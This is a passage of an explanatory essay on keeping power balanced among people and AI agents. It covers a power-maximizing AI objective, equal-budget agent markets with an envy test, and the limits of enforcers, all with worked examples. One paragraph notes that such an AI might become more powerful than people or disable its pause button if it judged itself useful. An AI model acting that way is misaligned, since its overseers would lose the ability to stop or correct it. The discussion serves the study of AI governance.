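*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes a total that does favour equality. The AI considers many goals that a person might have, estimates the probability that the person could reach each one, squares these probabilities and adds them up. The result, X, is an effective number of options. X is 2 for someone who can choose between two certain outcomes, and 1 for someone who can only choose between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes between them.

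At each moment, the AI prefers situations in which the following sum is as low as possible:

1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ

If one person has two options and another has eight, the sum is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. If both have four, it is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The AI prefers the lower sum, so it prefers the equal distribution even though that contains eight options in total rather than ten.

The sum also protects a person's last choice. Going from two options to one adds 0.5 to the sum, and fully making up for this requires benefits to at least two other people if everyone else already has two or more options. For example, if three people have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the AI leaves one person with a single option and gives the other two people five options each, the sum falls to 1.4. With a stronger aversion to inequality, more people would have to benefit to make up for one person's loss, but in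 a large population there may always be enough of them.

The AI prefers to divide resources equally if power grows roughly in proportion to resources, but it prefers to give everything to one person if extra resources increase power steeply enough. Early leads tend to grow under similar conditions, so the measure might fail just when an equal distribution matters most.

The paper's only simulation had one robot and one person, so it couldn't test how an AI would divide power among several people. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way without knowing where the person wanted to go.

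The sum excludes the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI might become more powerful than people while helping them, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful to people.

### Equal budgets for unequal agents

Markets can distribute resources without an AI judging how much power everyone has. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) discuss markets in which AI agents bid for computing power, data and other shared resources on behalf of their users. Drawing on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, they propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency at the start. The outcome would be fair if no user preferred another user's resources and unspent currency to their own, a condition called the *envy test*.

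Equal budgets don't make up for unequal skill, as Tomašev and colleagues partly concede. The envy test can detect some of the resulting differences. Suppose East and West each have 100 credits and want the same amount of computing time, but East's agent pays 60 credits for it and West's pays 40. East would rather have West's computing time and the 60 credits West has left, so the outcome fails the test.

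But suppose both pay 50 and West's agent gets three times as much done with the same computing time. West then produces three quarters of the total. East would gain nothing by swapping computing time with West, so the outcome passes. East might well envy West's agent, but the proposal covers only the resources agents use.

Anthropic's market partly tests equal budgets, because all participants started with $100. People represented by the stronger model still did better, but participants hardly noticed. An envy test that relied on users' complaints might therefore miss the difference.

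Equal budgets could still remove much of a rich user's advantage. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, bargaining position affected the split more than the choice of model did. Resetting the budgets regularly could also stop small gains from compounding. Suppose West's agent and East's agent each start with 100 credits, and West's wins 10 from East's in every round. If credits carry over, East's agent has nothing left after ten rounds. If both budgets reset to 100 before each round, West's agent never gets more than 20 credits ahead.

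This only works if users can't easily buy more credits with ordinary money and can't register more than once. If one of ten users opened ten accounts, that user would get ten of the 19 budgets, or 53 percent of all credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. They also note that people who don't have an agent, or don't want one to act for them, would need to be represented in some other way.

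The remaining gap in skill would be smaller if everyone could use an equally capable agent. But if all these agents ran on one company's model, that company could influence every bid.

### Who would enforce the conditions?

Someone has to apply these designs. Platform operators can decide which agents talk to each other, and developers decide what their agents learn to maximise. Some might apply the designs voluntarily, but a developer whose agents gave up 10 percent of their reward for independence could lose customers to a less careful rival.

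Tomašev and colleagues suggest that regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules and make it illegal to trade with unregistered agents. Agents may trade too fast for people to follow, so other AI agents would do much of the monitoring. Whoever controlled the register could exclude anyone from the market, and might therefore have more power over it than any trader.

It's hard to make an enforcer strong enough to restrain the leading agent but too weak to dominate. Suppose that among the lake countries, North has 40 units of power, East, South and West have 20 each, and the stronger side wins any conflict. To stop North without help, an enforcer needs more than 40 units. If it has fewer than 60, the other three countries can still remove it without North. An enforcer with 50 units meets both conditions, but if North bribes it, the two have 90 units against the other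 three countries' 60. Those three could defeat North and a bribed enforcer together only if the enforcer had fewer than 20 units, which is too few to stop North.

More generally, let s be the strongest agent's share of the agents' total power and e the enforcer's power as a fraction of that total. The enforcer can stop the strongest agent, and the others can defeat the two of them together, only if

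s < e < 1 − 2s

An enforcer can meet both conditions only when s is below 1/3. With four equally strong countries, an enforcer with between 25 and 50 percent of their total power would meet both. A safe enforcer is therefore much easier to set up before any agent has a large lead. Even then, the other agents would have to act together against a corrupt enforcer, and balancing coalitions often fail.

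An enforcer could manage with less power if it only had to provide information. An inspector with no boats could report how much water each country takes and leave the others to act against any country that breaks the treaty. The countries would then be less likely to notice a threat too late, but they would still have to agree on who should respond.

Dividing the work among several bodies can also help. Li and Dennis give the example of the three branches of the American government. In a market of AI agents, separate bodies could issue the currency, verify identities and judge violations. Tomašev and colleagues describe competing ways to prove that a user is a real person, including iris scans and networks of people who vouch for each other, so no single organisation would have to control who can enter. Agents could also refuse credentials from issuers they didn't trust.

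The bodies would have to stay independent, which might be difficult if they all relied on the same AI model or the same source of money. The strongest agents would have good reason to try to capture them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite spends more on informal power when the formal rules favour the citizens, so stricter rules may also lead these agents to try harder to corrupt whoever enforces them.
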